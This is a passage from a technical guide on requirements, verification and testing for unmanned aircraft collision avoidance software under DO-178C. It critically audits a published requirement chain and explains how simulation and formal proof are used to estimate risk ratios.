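**Two programmers should not be able to write different behaviour from the same requirement.** "Rank threats by time to collision", which is about as much as the published chain specifies, allows this. One programmer could use tau and another modified tau, which can rank the same two threats in opposite orders. LLR-2 allows only a trivial difference. Because its tolerance is 0.01 seconds, two correct programs may rank threats differently if their true values are less than 0.02 seconds apart. Testers should leave such pairs out of the tests.

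**Does the LLR only repeat its parent?** "The ranking function shall rank threats by urgency" would trace to SR-1 but give the programmer no new information. A quick check is to list what the LLR specifies that its parent doesn't. If the list is empty, the programmer will have to make the decisions that the LLR should have recorded.

A requirement should have a number, a unit and a recorded reason for the number. In the FAA handbook's incubator example, the alarm must sound within 5 seconds of a dangerous temperature, because the infant must be out within 15 seconds and the nurse needs 10. If a later study finds that nurses need 12 seconds, engineers can see from the recorded reason that the alarm now has only 3. LLR-3 should likewise record the reason for its 20 milliseconds, which is that they leave 30 of the 50 milliseconds for moving data in and out of the ranking software.

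**What happens outside the range?** LLR-3 fails here because it covers only up to 35 threats. The tracker never holds more than 35, so a count of 36 means that the data are corrupt, and a program that used the count unchecked would read memory beyond the end of the list. The author should add LLR-4: if the count exceeds 35, rank the first 35 and report a fault. When no output would be meaningful, the handbook advises writing "unspecified" so that users know not to rely on the output.

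### Sending a derived requirement back

LLR-4 is also derived, so it goes to the safety assessors along with HLR-3. The developer justifies HLR-3 by pointing out that the software classified the aircraft as a threat while its data was still valid. Dropping the aircraft from the list or ranking it last would assume that the danger had passed.

The assessors can see effects outside the ranking software. Suppose a radar fault freezes one track and makes its velocity invalid. HLR-3 keeps this track in first place for as long as the tracker retains it. If no manoeuvre avoids every threat, the next function may give priority to the first track on the list. It would then steer away from an aircraft that may no longer be there, and possibly into a real aircraft 10 seconds away. A sensor failure that invalidated every track would be worse, because the whole list would be sorted by track number, which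 is unrelated to urgency.

The assessors could reasonably accept HLR-3 on two conditions. When no manoeuvre avoids every threat, the manoeuvre software must give priority to the first threat on the list without a fault mark. The remote pilot must also get a warning when every threat has a fault mark. Each condition becomes a new requirement on another function. The programmer who wrote the ranking software could not have added these requirements, and they might not have been written without the review.

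It isn't always obvious whether a requirement is derived. HLR-1 has a parent, but "most urgent first" doesn't imply a distance of 2,200 feet, and a much smaller distance would reverse the order of some threats. An author in doubt should mark the value as derived, since an unnecessary safety review does much less harm than a missed one.

### Code and tests

In the code, each block carries the label of the LLR that it implements:

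```
if count > 35: count = 35; report fault       // LLR-4
for each of the first count threats:
    if any input is invalid:                  // LLR-1
        T = 0;  q = -1;  fault = true
    else:                                     // LLR-2
        fault = false
        q = x*x + y*y
        s = x*u + y*v
        if q <= D*D:                  T = 0
        else if q - D*D >= -600*s:    T = 600
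        else:                         T = (q - D*D) / (-s)
sort by T, then q, then track number          // LLR-3
```

A tester works out the expected results from the requirements, not the code, because an error in the code would otherwise also appear in the expected result and the test would pass. The aircraft are due north of the ownship and have valid data unless the table shows otherwise.

| Kind | Input | Expected result | Traces to |
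|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | One aircraft at 18,000 ft, closing at 600 ft/s | *T* = 29.55 s | LLR-2 |
| Normal | The same aircraft, and another at 1,200 ft closing at 17 ft/s | The nearer aircraft ranks first | LLR-2, LLR-3 |
| Boundary | 2,200 ft, closing at 100 ft/s | *T* = 0 | LLR-2 |
| Boundary | 2,201 ft, closing at 100 ft/s | *T* = 0.02 s | LLR-2 |
| Boundary | 5,000 ft, with no relative motion | *T* = 600 s | LLR-2 |
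| Boundary | Tracks 12 and 7, both 1,000 ft away, one north and one east | Track 7 ranks first | LLR-3 |
| Boundary | 35 threats, supplied in reverse order | Correct list within 20 ms on the flight computer | LLR-3 |
| Robustness | Track 3 directly overhead, and track 9 with an invalid velocity | Track 9 ranks first, marked as faulty | LLR-1, LLR-3 |
| Robustness | One aircraft at 60,001 ft | Marked as faulty | LLR-1 |
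| Robustness | A count of 36 | First 35 ranked, fault reported | LLR-4 |

The test at 5,000 feet catches a program that divides before checking whether the intruder is closing, and the test with an aircraft overhead catches one that wrongly sets *q* to 0. A simulation of ordinary traffic could easily miss both cases, because exact equality is rare there.

### When the sensor range changes

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the 8-mile sensor with one that detects aircraft at 12 miles. Neither SR-1 nor any of the HLRs mentions sensor range. An aircraft 12 miles ahead and closing at 800 knots will arrive in 54 seconds, so the software may well classify it as a threat. But it is about 72,900 feet away, beyond the 60,000-foot limit in LLR-1, so the software would mark it as faulty and rank it ahead of a valid threat only 20 seconds away.

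The old tests would not reveal this, and one of them passes only if the software marks an aircraft at 60,001 feet as faulty. The trace links wouldn't reveal it either. LLR-1 descends from HLR-3, a derived requirement with no parent, so a reviewer who followed the links down from the detection-range requirement would never reach it. Whoever writes a derived requirement should therefore record where its numbers come from, and in this case link the 60,000 feet to the sensor specification.

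With that link in place, the developer can follow the change through the chain:

| Item | Effect of the new sensor |
|---|---|
| Detection-range requirement | New value, which the safety assessors review |
| Tracker capacity | The sensor covers 2.25 times the area, so 35 aircraft may no longer be enough |
| HLR-1 to HLR-3 | Text unchanged |
| LLR-1 | Position limit rises, for example to 90,000 ft |
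| LLR-2 | Text unchanged, but the tester adds cases at the longer ranges |
| LLR-3 and LLR-4 | New limit and a new timing test if the tracker capacity rises |
| Code | One or two constants change |
| Tests | An aircraft at 60,001 ft is now valid, and the robustness test moves to 90,001 ft |

The FAA calls this work a change impact analysis when it has already approved the software being changed. The analysis determines what the change affects and what the developer must verify again. Under the FAA's best practices, it should cover affected requirements, design and code, even if nobody has edited them. LLR-2 is one such requirement. If the new sensor had a shorter range, the upward links would matter more, because the developer would have to show that the system still had enough time to react and manoeuvre.

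With a better division of work, the ranking software would not have needed to change. The FAA handbook recommends that functions exchange only stable concepts and that a single function contain any details that are likely to change. The sensor's maximum range is such a detail, and the tracker already depends on it. If the tracker checked the range and passed on only the validity flag, LLR-1 would need no sensor-specific limit and would not have to change when the sensor is replaced.

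## Auditing a published requirement chain

In September 2025, researchers at Polytechnique Montréal published a requirement chain for an unmanned aircraft's collision avoidance system, built to assurance level B. This is the project in which Alloy found a threat that triggered no manoeuvre. The researchers started from the functions in NASA's Access 5 document and published every system requirement and LLR, so a reader can follow each trace link and check whether the lower requirement satisfies the upper one. In several links it doesn't, although the project's tools reported the links as complete.

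### What the team built

| Stage | Result | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements allocated to software | 19 | Alloy |
| HLRs | 14, plus two derived | Alloy |
| Architecture | Six functions, from detecting traffic to commanding a manoeuvre | SPIN |
| LLRs | 32, plus five under the derived HLRs | Alloy |
| Code | C, mostly generated from a model | Simulink, ESBMC |
| Tests | 44 | LDRA |

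SPIN explores the orders in which communicating processes can run and checks whether a stated property always holds. Simulink models software as connected blocks, and a companion tool turns the blocks into C. ESBMC searches C code for errors such as overflows and invalid memory accesses. The LDRA suite stores the trace links, checks the code against a coding standard, runs tests and measures how much of the code the tests exercise.

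Some of the work was manual. When the team tried to generate code from the whole Simulink model, the tool produced no code for many subsystems. The team generated code for each subsystem separately and wrote the code that joins them by hand, including the data exchange and timing. Independent reviewers also worked through checklists based on DO-178C's objectives and found inputs missing from the architecture diagrams.

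### The threat that triggered no manoeuvre

Zrelli's doctoral thesis on the same project, *Enhancing DO-178C Compliance in Safety-Critical Software* (2025), reports that formal checks in Alloy first exposed ambiguous threat priorities and wrong assumptions about detection range in the system requirements. The team corrected these errors before writing the HLRs.

The most valuable result came from the HLRs. HLR_008 required the system to determine a manoeuvre, and HLR_009 required it to command one. Each looks reasonable alone, and both had trace links to their parents. The team then used Alloy to check whether every identified threat had an active manoeuvre against it, and Alloy found a case in which a threat had none.

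Zrelli traces the counterexample to three gaps in the HLRs, which didn't specify when a manoeuvre must start, which of several threats takes priority, or when to change or end a manoeuvre. The team rewrote both HLRs and added two derived ones, DHLR_008a and DHLR_008b. One of the new LLRs assigns a manoeuvre to every threat "unless a higher-priority threat takes precedence". When the team ran the check again, Alloy found no counterexample.

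This was a dangerous omission, and the team found it before writing any code. However, the repaired check, as the thesis prints it, doesn't match the repaired requirement. For every threat, it demands both of the following:

- an active manoeuvre covers the threat;
- no other threat is both more severe and closer in time.

The formula joins the two conditions with "and", but the second should be an exception to the first. The correct version would require an active manoeuvre *or* a more urgent threat. Suppose one threat is 10 seconds away and a less severe one is 40 seconds away. The requirement allows the response to the second threat to wait, but the printed formula is false for that threat because a more urgent one exists. Any model that allows this ordinary situation should yield a counterexample. Since Alloy reported none, either the model excluded the situation or the team ran a different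 formula from the one in the thesis.

### A detection range that no sensor can satisfy

HLR_002 requires the system to detect cooperative traffic at 20 nautical miles (37,040 metres) or more, and LLR_010 repeats the figure. But LLR_002, which traces to HLR_001, accepts "DetectionRange" values only between 0.2 and 3,000 metres.

HLR_002 fails under either reading of "DetectionRange". If the term means the sensor's maximum range, no sensor passes both checks. If it means the measured distance to an aircraft, the software rejects every aircraft more than 3,000 metres away.

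The limit matters because 3,000 metres is only 1.62 nautical miles. A 200-knot ownship whose software reacts within five seconds needs 1.56 nautical miles when it meets a 250-knot intruder head-on, so a faster intruder would leave too little time.

The angles have a similar problem. LLR_002 accepts a horizontal field of regard between −110 and 110 degrees, while LLR_011 requires at least ±110 degrees, as NASA did. If both refer to the sensor's coverage, only a sensor that covers exactly ±110 degrees passes, and one with all-round coverage fails. The same variable seems to stand for both the sensor's coverage and the direction of a detected aircraft.

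LLR_002 also doesn't specify what happens when the check fails. Under the next three LLRs, the software reads the aircraft's orientation, position and sensor measurements only "when SensorInput data is validated". Under LLR_001, it raises an alert only if the sensor's status is bad. If a healthy sensor reported a range of 37,040 metres, the data would fail validation, processing would stop, and the function would be lost with no requirement to alert the remote pilot.

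The chain also records no derivation for the 20 miles. NASA left the detection range as "TBD", and the only Montréal rationale for the figure is that detecting cooperative traffic is essential. Without a recorded derivation, a reviewer can't tell whether to correct LLR_002 or lower HLR_002.

### Tracking that starts too late and stops too early

HLR_001 requires detection throughout the surveillance volume, and HLR_005 requires the system to track what it detects. The LLRs do something else:

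1. LLR_007 calculates a "conflict region" around the ownship from a horizontal radius and a vertical measure, neither of which has a value.
2. LLR_008 checks whether the other aircraft is inside this region.
3. LLR_009 outputs a detection only if it is.
4. LLR_014 starts a track only after that output.

An aircraft outside the conflict region therefore never gets a track, and no HLR mentions such a region. If the region's radius were 2,200 feet, an intruder closing at 450 knots would cover that distance in 2.9 seconds. The tracker would take two of those seconds to collect three detections, one second apart, before it had even a rough velocity.

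The region resembles the "hockey puck" in NASA's document, where an aircraft is a threat if its *projected* path enters the puck. The Montréal LLRs use the aircraft's current position instead and apply the test before tracking, when the system has no velocity from which to project a path.

This is derived behaviour, since it adds a filter that the HLRs don't contain, but the trace table records LLR_007 to LLR_009 as developed from HLR_001. With that link, the requirements look complete, and the filter misses the safety review that a derived requirement would have received.

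Tracks can also end too early. LLR_016 keeps a track only until the aircraft "is no longer detected or poses no threat", with no allowance for a missed scan. LLR_008b-03, one of the five LLRs under the derived HLRs, ends a manoeuvre when the threat "is no longer detected". The software would end an avoidance turn as soon as the bank hid the intruder from a fixed sensor. The team introduced this new hazard when it added LLR_008b-03 as part of the fix for the missing manoeuvre.

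### Missing numbers and repeated parents

Two LLRs still contain placeholders. LLR_015 requires "at least X updates per second", and LLR_017 requires a track accuracy of "Y meters and Z meters/second". The team could have derived X from its own HLR_004, which requires an average of at least one detection per second. Y and Z have no such source. NASA gave no number for track accuracy either, so the number is missing at all three levels of requirements.

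LLR_017 would not be a good LLR even with Y and Z filled in, because a programmer can't write a line of code that makes a track accurate to within five metres. The accuracy requirement belongs in an HLR, along with the sensor errors and flight paths for which it must hold. The LLR should specify the filter and its gains.

HLR_014 requires the system to "minimize false alarms", and LLR_032 adds only that it shall use "mitigation strategies" to do so. A system that never manoeuvres would meet HLR_014. HLR_013 requires communication "in real-time" but sets no maximum delay, so a tester can't decide whether a two-second delay passes.

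Ten of the 32 numbered LLRs do little more than repeat their parent requirements. LLR_010 to LLR_013 restate the sensor's required range, angles and update rate, with "validate" or "ensure" in place of "detect". Software can report that a sensor is too slow but can't speed it up, so these requirements belong in the sensor's specification. LLR_027 to LLR_032 repeat the HLRs on data integrity, self-tests, redundancy, communication and false alarms. They assign these duties to "the CAS" as a whole, and none of the six functions in the architecture is responsible for them.

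The requirements for the central calculations also lack detail. LLR_020 requires the software to calculate time to collision but gives no formula. LLR_021 requires it to rank "traffic elements" by that time, smallest first, although HLR_007 calls for a ranking of threats only. Neither LLR prevents a departing aircraft with a negative time from ranking first. LLR_022 requires the software to calculate a manoeuvre and LLR_023 requires it to select the "most appropriate" one, but neither specifies the inputs, the aircraft's limits or the separation to achieve.

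The generated code calculates a manoeuvre, so these decisions must have been made somewhere, presumably in the Simulink model. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, allows a design model to serve as the LLRs, and the team could have used its model for this purpose. Instead, it reviewed and traced the written LLRs, which leave the main decisions open.

### What disappeared from the Access 5 requirements

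Comparing the chain with its source reveals omissions that no trace tool could find, because a requirement that nobody copied into the chain has no links for the tool to check.

| NASA's document | Montréal chain |
|---|---|
| Guidance that creates a more hazardous situation: about 1 in 1 million flight hours | Absent |
| Unnecessary evasions: about 1 in 10,000 hours near airports and 1 in 100,000 en route | "Minimize false alarms" |
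| The effect of each manoeuvre on other tracked aircraft | Absent |
| The aircraft's response characteristics as an input | Absent |
| Capacity for at least 35 tracks | Absent |
| Continued operation after a single failure | "Redundancy strategies" |
| No autonomous manoeuvres | The system "shall autonomously determine" a manoeuvre |

NASA offered its numbers as guidelines, so the Montréal team was free to change or reject them. A reviewer would expect the team to record its reason for doing so.

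The missing limit on hazardous guidance has the most serious consequences. A programmer can't implement "once in 1 million hours" directly, so the system designers have to translate it into specific behaviour, most importantly a check of each candidate manoeuvre against every tracked aircraft. LLR_022 calculates a manoeuvre for each threat separately, and LLR_08a-02 lets the manoeuvre for the most urgent threat override the others.

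The chain contains no requirement to consider an aircraft that isn't a threat, such as one flying parallel to the ownship, so an avoidance turn towards such an aircraft would satisfy every LLR. The project's failure analysis doesn't cover this case either. It lists software bugs, delays, overload and bad data as causes of a wrong manoeuvre, but doesn't include the case where a manoeuvre avoids one aircraft and endangers another.

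The requirement on the aircraft's response characteristics would be easy to restore, for example by giving the manoeuvre function the current maximum turn and climb rates.

The word "autonomously" first appears in HLR_008, not in its parent requirements. NASA had assumed that a pilot would decide, and removing that decision changes the hazards, so HLR_008 needed a safety review.

It also affects the assurance level. Zrelli writes that any failure of the system "could lead to catastrophic consequences", which would normally call for level A. None of the architecture's six functions is an independent monitor that could justify level B. A reviewer's note on the architecture reads "Only 1 partition", so software partitioning would not keep a fault in one function from affecting the others.

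### What the formal checks tested

Alloy builds all the cases it can from a limited number of objects and a limited range of integers, and looks for one that breaks the stated rule, so it doesn't examine every possible system. The published run for HLR_001 allowed up to five objects of each kind and used four-bit integers, which run from −8 to 7.

The rule in that run concerned a sensor's range and angles. Zrelli's printed formula compares the angles with 110 and 15 degrees, neither of which fits in a signed four-bit integer. If the tool kept only the lowest four bits of each number, 110 would become −2 and −110 would become 2. The formula would then require an angle to be at least 2 and at most −2, which is impossible. A model can avoid this problem by representing angles with small codes, such as 0 for "outside the field" and 1 for "inside", but the printed formula doesn't do that. The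 result therefore isn't evidence that the software respects the ±110-degree limit.

The formula wouldn't establish HLR_001 even with larger integers. HLR_001 requires the system to detect traffic, but the formula only checks that the sensor's values lie within limits, much as LLR_002 does. A system that received valid data and ignored every aircraft would pass. The formula is also true whenever there is no sensor input.

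The team ran a separate check for contradictions among the LLRs and found none, although LLR_002 and LLR_010 contradict each other on detection range. The check may have missed this because Alloy built an example without sensor data, or because the model left out the numbers. In either case, the result does not support the team's conclusion that the LLRs are consistent.

Alloy's message was that the assertion "may be valid", which the team reported as confirmation. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) notes that DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, emphasises *sound* methods, which never report that a property holds when it does not. Alloy's search justifies a conclusion only within its limits, so a certification argument would have to show why five objects and sixteen integers are enough. A counterexample is conclusive however small the search,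 because one valid case of a threat without a manoeuvre proves that the modelled requirements allow it.

The SPIN checks have a different problem. The team described its second claim, c2, as "Detection of traffic leads to a maneuver command". With *p* for "the software is reporting a detection" and *q* for "the software is sending a manoeuvre command", the published formula has this form:

$$\Box p \rightarrow \Diamond q$$

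The box means "always" and the diamond means "eventually". As printed, the formula means that *if traffic is always detected*, a command eventually follows. In the model, *p* is true only while the detection process is at one step. If the process is ever at another step, "always *p*" is false and the whole formula is true, whether or not a command follows. The third claim, that collision evaluation follows detection, has the same structure.

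The team probably meant this:

$$\Box (p \rightarrow \Diamond q)$$

Now every detection must lead to a manoeuvre command, even if the detected aircraft is flying away or will pass at a safe distance. The left-hand side should be a confirmed threat, not a detection. The first claim is broader still, because as printed it requires manoeuvre commands to keep recurring for ever, even when no other aircraft is present.

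"Eventually" also sets no deadline, so a command that arrives after the collision satisfies all of these formulas. A separate timing requirement would have to cover this. The team writes that it checked for dangerous manoeuvres too, but the three published claims only require something to happen, so none of them forbids a wrong command. A useful addition would be a claim that the software never commands a new manoeuvre unless a threat exists.

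SPIN reported no violations, but it listed parts of the model that it never reached. The team interpreted some of these as cases in which a detected threat led to no command, or in which evaluation did not consistently follow detection. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that the model satisfied all the properties. The team writes that it addressed the findings iteratively, but gives no results from a second run in its account of the design phase.

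The ESBMC result is stronger than Alloy's because the tool unrolled the program's loops to a depth of 33 and reported that this covered all reachable states. It supports the claim that the code, as set up for the check, is free of the errors ESBMC looks for, such as overflows and invalid memory accesses. However, the team restricted the sensor inputs to a range it considered suitable. If that range came from LLR_002, the check excluded aircraft more than 3,000 metres away.

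### Objectives marked as fulfilled

The project's management tool marks every published DO-178C objective for the requirements, design and code as "Fulfilled", at 100%, but the evidence doesn't support all of these entries.

| Reported as fulfilled | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| LLRs are accurate, consistent and verifiable | X, Y and Z remain, and two LLRs contradict each other on range |
| Algorithms in the HLRs are accurate | HLR_007 ranks threats by time to collision but gives no formula |
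| Output of software integration is complete and correct | The team did not fully carry out integration |
| Parameter data file is correct, complete and verified | The team planned to generate this file in later work |

The 100% appears in a column headed "Placeholders", which suggests that the tool checks whether each evidence slot is filled, not whether the evidence is adequate. Such a count helps a project manager see which documents are missing, but an assessor has to read the documents to judge the evidence.

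In the first coverage measurements, tests executed 62% of the statements in the file that determines the manoeuvre and covered 39% of its decision outcomes. Level B requires the developer to account for everything the tests leave out. The team attributed part of the shortfall to support functions that Simulink added, including one that checks whether a value is a valid number. If no test reached that function, the tests probably never gave this part of the software an invalid number, which a collision avoidance system must be able to handle.

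These early figures were presented as a baseline. Zrelli reports significant improvement after the team added sensor inputs and repeated the measurements several times. All 44 test cases passed, but there are 37 LLRs. That is little more than one test per LLR, too few to give each a normal case, a boundary case and an invalid input. The thesis also reports 100% coverage of requirements by test cases. For LLR_017, coverage can only mean that a link to a test exists, because nobody can write a pass criterion for "Y meters".

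### What the authors claim

The project demonstrates a method and is not a product ready for approval. It aimed to show that formal tools and automated trace links can work together on one system, and it caught a serious error before it reached the code. The paper states that integration was not fully carried out, and that automated integration tests and verification of the whole system remain to be done. Zrelli adds that the method depends on qualified tools and requires specialist knowledge. Another part of the thesis proposes a restricted form of English for requirements, to reduce the ambiguity of ordinary prose.

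The companion journal article, *Integrating formal methods and automated tools for DO-178C compliance in UAV software* (Zrelli, Amaral Misson and colleagues, 2026), presents the same level B case study but makes a stronger claim. Its abstract describes the results as "certification-ready evidence", with complete trace links, summaries of formal proofs and reports on decision coverage. It doesn't mention a review by a certification authority. The September 2025 requirements are not certification-ready, and any evidence built on them would need rework once the team corrected the detection range, the start of tracking and the missing values.

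### Three corrected requirements

The table rewrites three of the most dangerous defects. Its numerical limits are illustrative, except for the 20-mile detection range (37,040 metres) in the first two tests.

| Replaces | Corrected wording | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Range and angle checks in LLR_002 and LLR_010 to LLR_012 | For each detection, TrafficDetection shall check that the measured distance is a number from 0 to 46,300 metres, the bearing a number from −180 to 180 degrees and the elevation a number from −90 to 90 degrees. If any check fails, it shall discard the detection and send a sensor-fault alert | Accepts an aircraft at 37,040 metres. Discards one at 46,301 metres and sends the alert |
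| Conflict region and start of tracking in LLR_007 to LLR_009 and LLR_014 | At each update, TrafficTracking shall start a tentative track for every accepted detection that matches no existing track, wherever the aircraft is. It shall confirm the track once three of the first five updates, counting the one that started it, contain a matching detection | An aircraft 37,040 metres away, detected on updates 1, 2 and 4, has a confirmed track at update 4 |
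| Loss of detection in LLR_016 and LLR_008b-03 | If the sensor stops detecting a threat during a manoeuvre, the software shall keep it as a threat, at the position predicted from its last velocity, until that position is more than 6,000 feet away and moving away. ManeuverCommand shall not end the manoeuvre while any threat remains | The ownship banks and loses sight of an approaching aircraft 3,000 feet away. The manoeuvre continues |

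The first correction separates a measurement from the sensor's capability. The 20-mile detection range and the required field of regard go into the sensor's specification, where flight tests can verify them. The upper limit of 46,300 metres (25 nautical miles) leaves a margin beyond the required range. The limit should have a trace link to that specification, so that it is reviewed whenever the sensor changes.

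The second needs another LLR to define a "matching" detection, for example by its distance from the predicted position. If the designers want to keep a conflict region, they should move it to the collision evaluation function, give it dimensions and apply it to the predicted path.

The third needs the closest safety review. It protects against an intruder that the sensor has lost, but it also retains a false track for longer, so the ownship could continue turning away from an aircraft that doesn't exist. The assessors might accept this if the software checks the continued turn against all other traffic, or they might ask for the software to warn the remote pilot after a time limit. Either condition would become a new requirement with its own trace link and test.

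## Verifying by simulation, proof and test

Applicants can test whether a routine returns the right time to closest approach. They estimate risk ratios by simulation, because checking whether the system prevents 82% of NMACs takes thousands of encounters. They use proof to show that a formula works for every pair of positions and velocities, since there are too many pairs to test individually. Bench and flight tests then check the finished equipment and the assumptions behind the simulations and proofs.

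### From recorded traffic to a risk ratio

An encounter model is a statistical description of how aircraft fly near one another. Its builders use recorded tracks to count how often aircraft at each height and speed turn, climb or accelerate. A computer then generates new flight paths in which these manoeuvres occur with the same frequencies. For encounters without a controller, Serres and colleagues generated two paths at a time and kept or discarded each pair according to its vertical miss distance. They then rotated the paths to give a chosen horizontal miss distance.

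The program then simulates each encounter twice, first with the system off and then with it on. In the second run, it adds sensor errors to the intruder's true position every second and delays the data as they pass through the tracker and the avoidance software to the modelled pilot.

The error model has to resemble the real sensor. The Lincoln Laboratory radar model has random errors of 70 feet in range and 1 degree in angle, plus a bias that stays fixed for the whole encounter. Errors in the positions the ground radar reports drift over a minute or more, so averaging a few updates doesn't remove them. The models assume that the airborne radar never misses an aircraft inside its coverage, which is optimistic. An applicant whose radar misses some aircraft needs to model that too, or the risk ratio will be too low.

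The intruder in these runs follows its drawn path whatever the ownship does. A real pilot might see the ownship and turn, which could reduce or increase the risk of collision, or might follow a TCAS advisory. The team planned runs with TCAS active on the intruder but left them for later. It also warned that its version of DAIDALUS didn't fully implement the rules for adjusting guidance to the intruder's TCAS.

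Simulation can also determine requirements on delay. Near airports, increasing constant delay from four to five seconds raised the risk ratio from 0.134 to 0.204, a rise of just over 50%, not the 60% the team states. A single five-second break in the data link, starting at the first urgent warning, gave a ratio of 0.185. One extra second of constant delay therefore did about as much harm as a five-second break. With a constant delay, the pilot always acts on old data, whereas after a break the pilot sees the current situation. Requirements should therefore limit constant delay and breaks separately.

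### Unresolved and induced NMACs

An unresolved near mid-air collision (NMAC) happens with or without the collision avoidance system, while an induced NMAC happens only with it. The Lincoln Laboratory results show why an applicant should report the two types separately. All four rows are for the medium-altitude aircraft.

| Encounters and sensors | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
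| No controller, ADS-B | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.040 |
| Near airports, ground radar and transponder interrogation | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Controller involved, ground radar | 0.032 | 0.239 | 0.271 |
| The same, with four times the error in vertical speed | 0.068 | 2.104 | 2.172 |

In the last row, the system prevented 93% of the original NMACs but caused so many new ones that the total more than doubled. Reporting only the share prevented would have made this system look excellent.

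The two kinds of NMAC also need different remedies. Unresolved NMACs mostly come from intruders that turn late or that the sensor detects late, while induced ones often come from poor tracks. The team tested restricting the ownship to turns in encounters without a controller, with four times the default errors in height and vertical speed. The induced part fell from 0.43 to 0.17, but the unresolved part rose from 0.18 to 0.21 because the ownship could no longer make some useful climbs and descents.

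### How many encounters, and how many flight hours

Suppose a simulation contains 10,000 encounters that end in an NMAC without the system, and 1,800 of them still do with it. The unresolved part of the risk ratio is 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval of

$$0.18 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{10{,}000}} = 0.18 \pm 0.0075$$

Even with no induced NMACs, this doesn't show that the system meets a limit of 0.18, because the true value could be as high as 0.1875. If the true ratio is 0.17, about 5,400 such encounters will usually bring the upper end of the interval down to 0.18. If it is 0.179, the same demonstration takes about 565,000 encounters, so designing in extra safety margin can greatly reduce the computing time needed.

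Now suppose the full simulation had a million encounters, and 400 of the 990,000 harmless ones became NMACs with the system on. The induced part is 0.04, plus or minus 0.004. The total is 0.22, so the system fails.

NMACs are so rare that most simulations use importance sampling, drawing close passes more often than they occur and giving each one less weight. If close passes make up 1% of real encounters but half of the simulated ones, each counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of an encounter, and every other encounter counts as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. This makes the estimate of the unresolved part precise. But one induced NMAC that begins as a distant pass then carries as much weight as 99 that begin as close ones, so a few cases can account for most of the induced part.

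The simple formula doesn't work with weights, so Serres and colleagues used bootstrapping. They drew random resamples from their own results, recalculated the ratio for each and took the range that held 95% of those ratios. For the fast aircraft with radar and transponder interrogation in controlled encounters, a million encounters gave a ratio of 0.113, with an interval from 0.085 to 0.181. For the same aircraft near airports, with ground radar in place of airborne radar, about two million encounters gave a ratio of 0.089, with an interval from 0.087 to 0.092. Weighting is a likely reason the second interval is narrower. The team used only 100 resamples, so each end of an interval depends on the two or three most extreme values.

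Acceptance decisions should use the interval around the risk ratio. The team considered a three-second link interruption acceptable because its risk ratio, 0.155, was less than 25% above the baseline of 0.134. But the interval extends to 0.175, which is above the 25% limit of 0.167. The baseline and three-second runs used the same encounters, so bootstrapping the difference between them would have given a more precise result than comparing either interval with a fixed limit.

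Flight hours alone can't replace these calculations. If induced NMACs occur at random at a rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million hours, this probability must be no more than 5% at that rate:

$$e^{-T/1{,}000{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \approx 3{,}000{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

A hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than eight years to accumulate the required flight hours, with no induced NMAC and no software change that affected the result. One induced NMAC would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

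To get an hourly rate from simulation, the applicant multiplies the probability of an induced NMAC per encounter by the number of encounters per flight hour. The 400 induced NMACs in a million encounters give a probability of 0.0004 per encounter. If the aircraft has such an encounter once in 1,000 flight hours, the rate is 0.4 per million hours, which passes, but at one encounter in 100 hours it rises to 4 per million and fails. The applicant therefore needs a measured encounter rate that uses the same definition of an encounter as the simulation. Serres and colleagues left that step to the later safety assessment.

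### When the encounter model is wrong

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If the model generates unrepresentative encounters, simulating a million of them will give a narrow interval around the wrong value.

The Lincoln Laboratory runs show how large this effect can be. The team tested the same airborne radars, well-clear definition and delay in two sets of encounters. For the medium-altitude aircraft, the risk ratio was 0.20 in encounters without a controller and 0.58 in encounters with one. For the slow aircraft, it was 0.31 and 0.93. The team attributes the difference mainly to faster closing speeds in the encounters with a controller. An applicant who chose the wrong set for the slow aircraft could therefore claim that the system prevents about two thirds of NMACs when it prevents about 7%.

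Late manoeuvres matter as much. When Chen and colleagues removed every encounter in which either aircraft manoeuvred within 30 seconds of closest approach, the ratios were much lower. A model in which intruders fly straighter than real pilots do would likewise make the system look safer than it is. The ownship's paths are uncertain too, because there is little routine unmanned traffic to record. Chen and colleagues took these paths from NASA's projections of 19 kinds of mission, which are based on expert opinion and economic analysis.

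The simulated encounters omit some hazards. Both studies simulated one intruder at a time, so a turn away from one aircraft could never create a conflict with another. An applicant can add encounters with three or more aircraft, but must then justify how often they occur. Only Serres and colleagues covered flight below 500 feet above the ground, and only with the ownship taking off or landing at an airport. The results therefore provide little evidence about the 20 kg delivery drone cruising at 300 feet, where crop dusters and helicopters are the main concern.

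Exclusions need the same scrutiny. For some of its runs near airports, the Lincoln Laboratory team left out encounters in which DAIDALUS marked every climb and descent as unsafe. These made up about 4% of the encounters with an alert. The team didn't expect this to happen in service, but assessors want to see encounters in which the software finds no safe option, so an applicant should report the ratio with and without such exclusions.

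ASTM F3442 addresses part of the problem by requiring encounters to have realistic speeds, climb rates and geometries for the airspace class, altitude and region. Any limitation of the encounter set becomes a limitation on the equipment. For instance, if the set contains no helicopters, the applicant has no basis for claiming the risk ratio around a heliport.

### What NASA proved about DAIDALUS

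A proof can cover every case instead of a sample. Muñoz and colleagues wrote the DAIDALUS algorithms as mathematical definitions in PVS, a program in which a person constructs a proof and the computer checks every step. One theorem shows that the algorithm marks a step of a simulated turn as a conflict exactly when flying that manoeuvre would lead to a loss of well clear with another aircraft within the look-ahead time. This rules out both missed and false conflicts for every combination of positions and velocities.

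The theorem assumes that traffic flies straight at constant speed, the ownship turns at a constant rate, and the positions are correct. Each assumption becomes either a requirement on another part of the system or a gap that simulation must fill. For example, an intruder that turns can cause a loss of well clear without contradicting the theorem. The proof also takes the definition of well clear as given, so it is not evidence that 4,000 feet of separation is enough.

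The theorem covers the PVS model but not the code that aircraft run. NASA wrote the Java and C++ versions to mirror the model closely, then ran the model and the code on the same inputs and compared the results, a method called model animation. The inputs came from 95 difficult encounters that the US Air Force, Lincoln Laboratory and NASA had designed together, averaging 180 time steps each. Yes-or-no results had to match. Rounding makes small differences inevitable in the bands of safe and unsafe manoeuvres, so the team picked 400 random points in each band and counted a disagreement if more than 1% of them differed.

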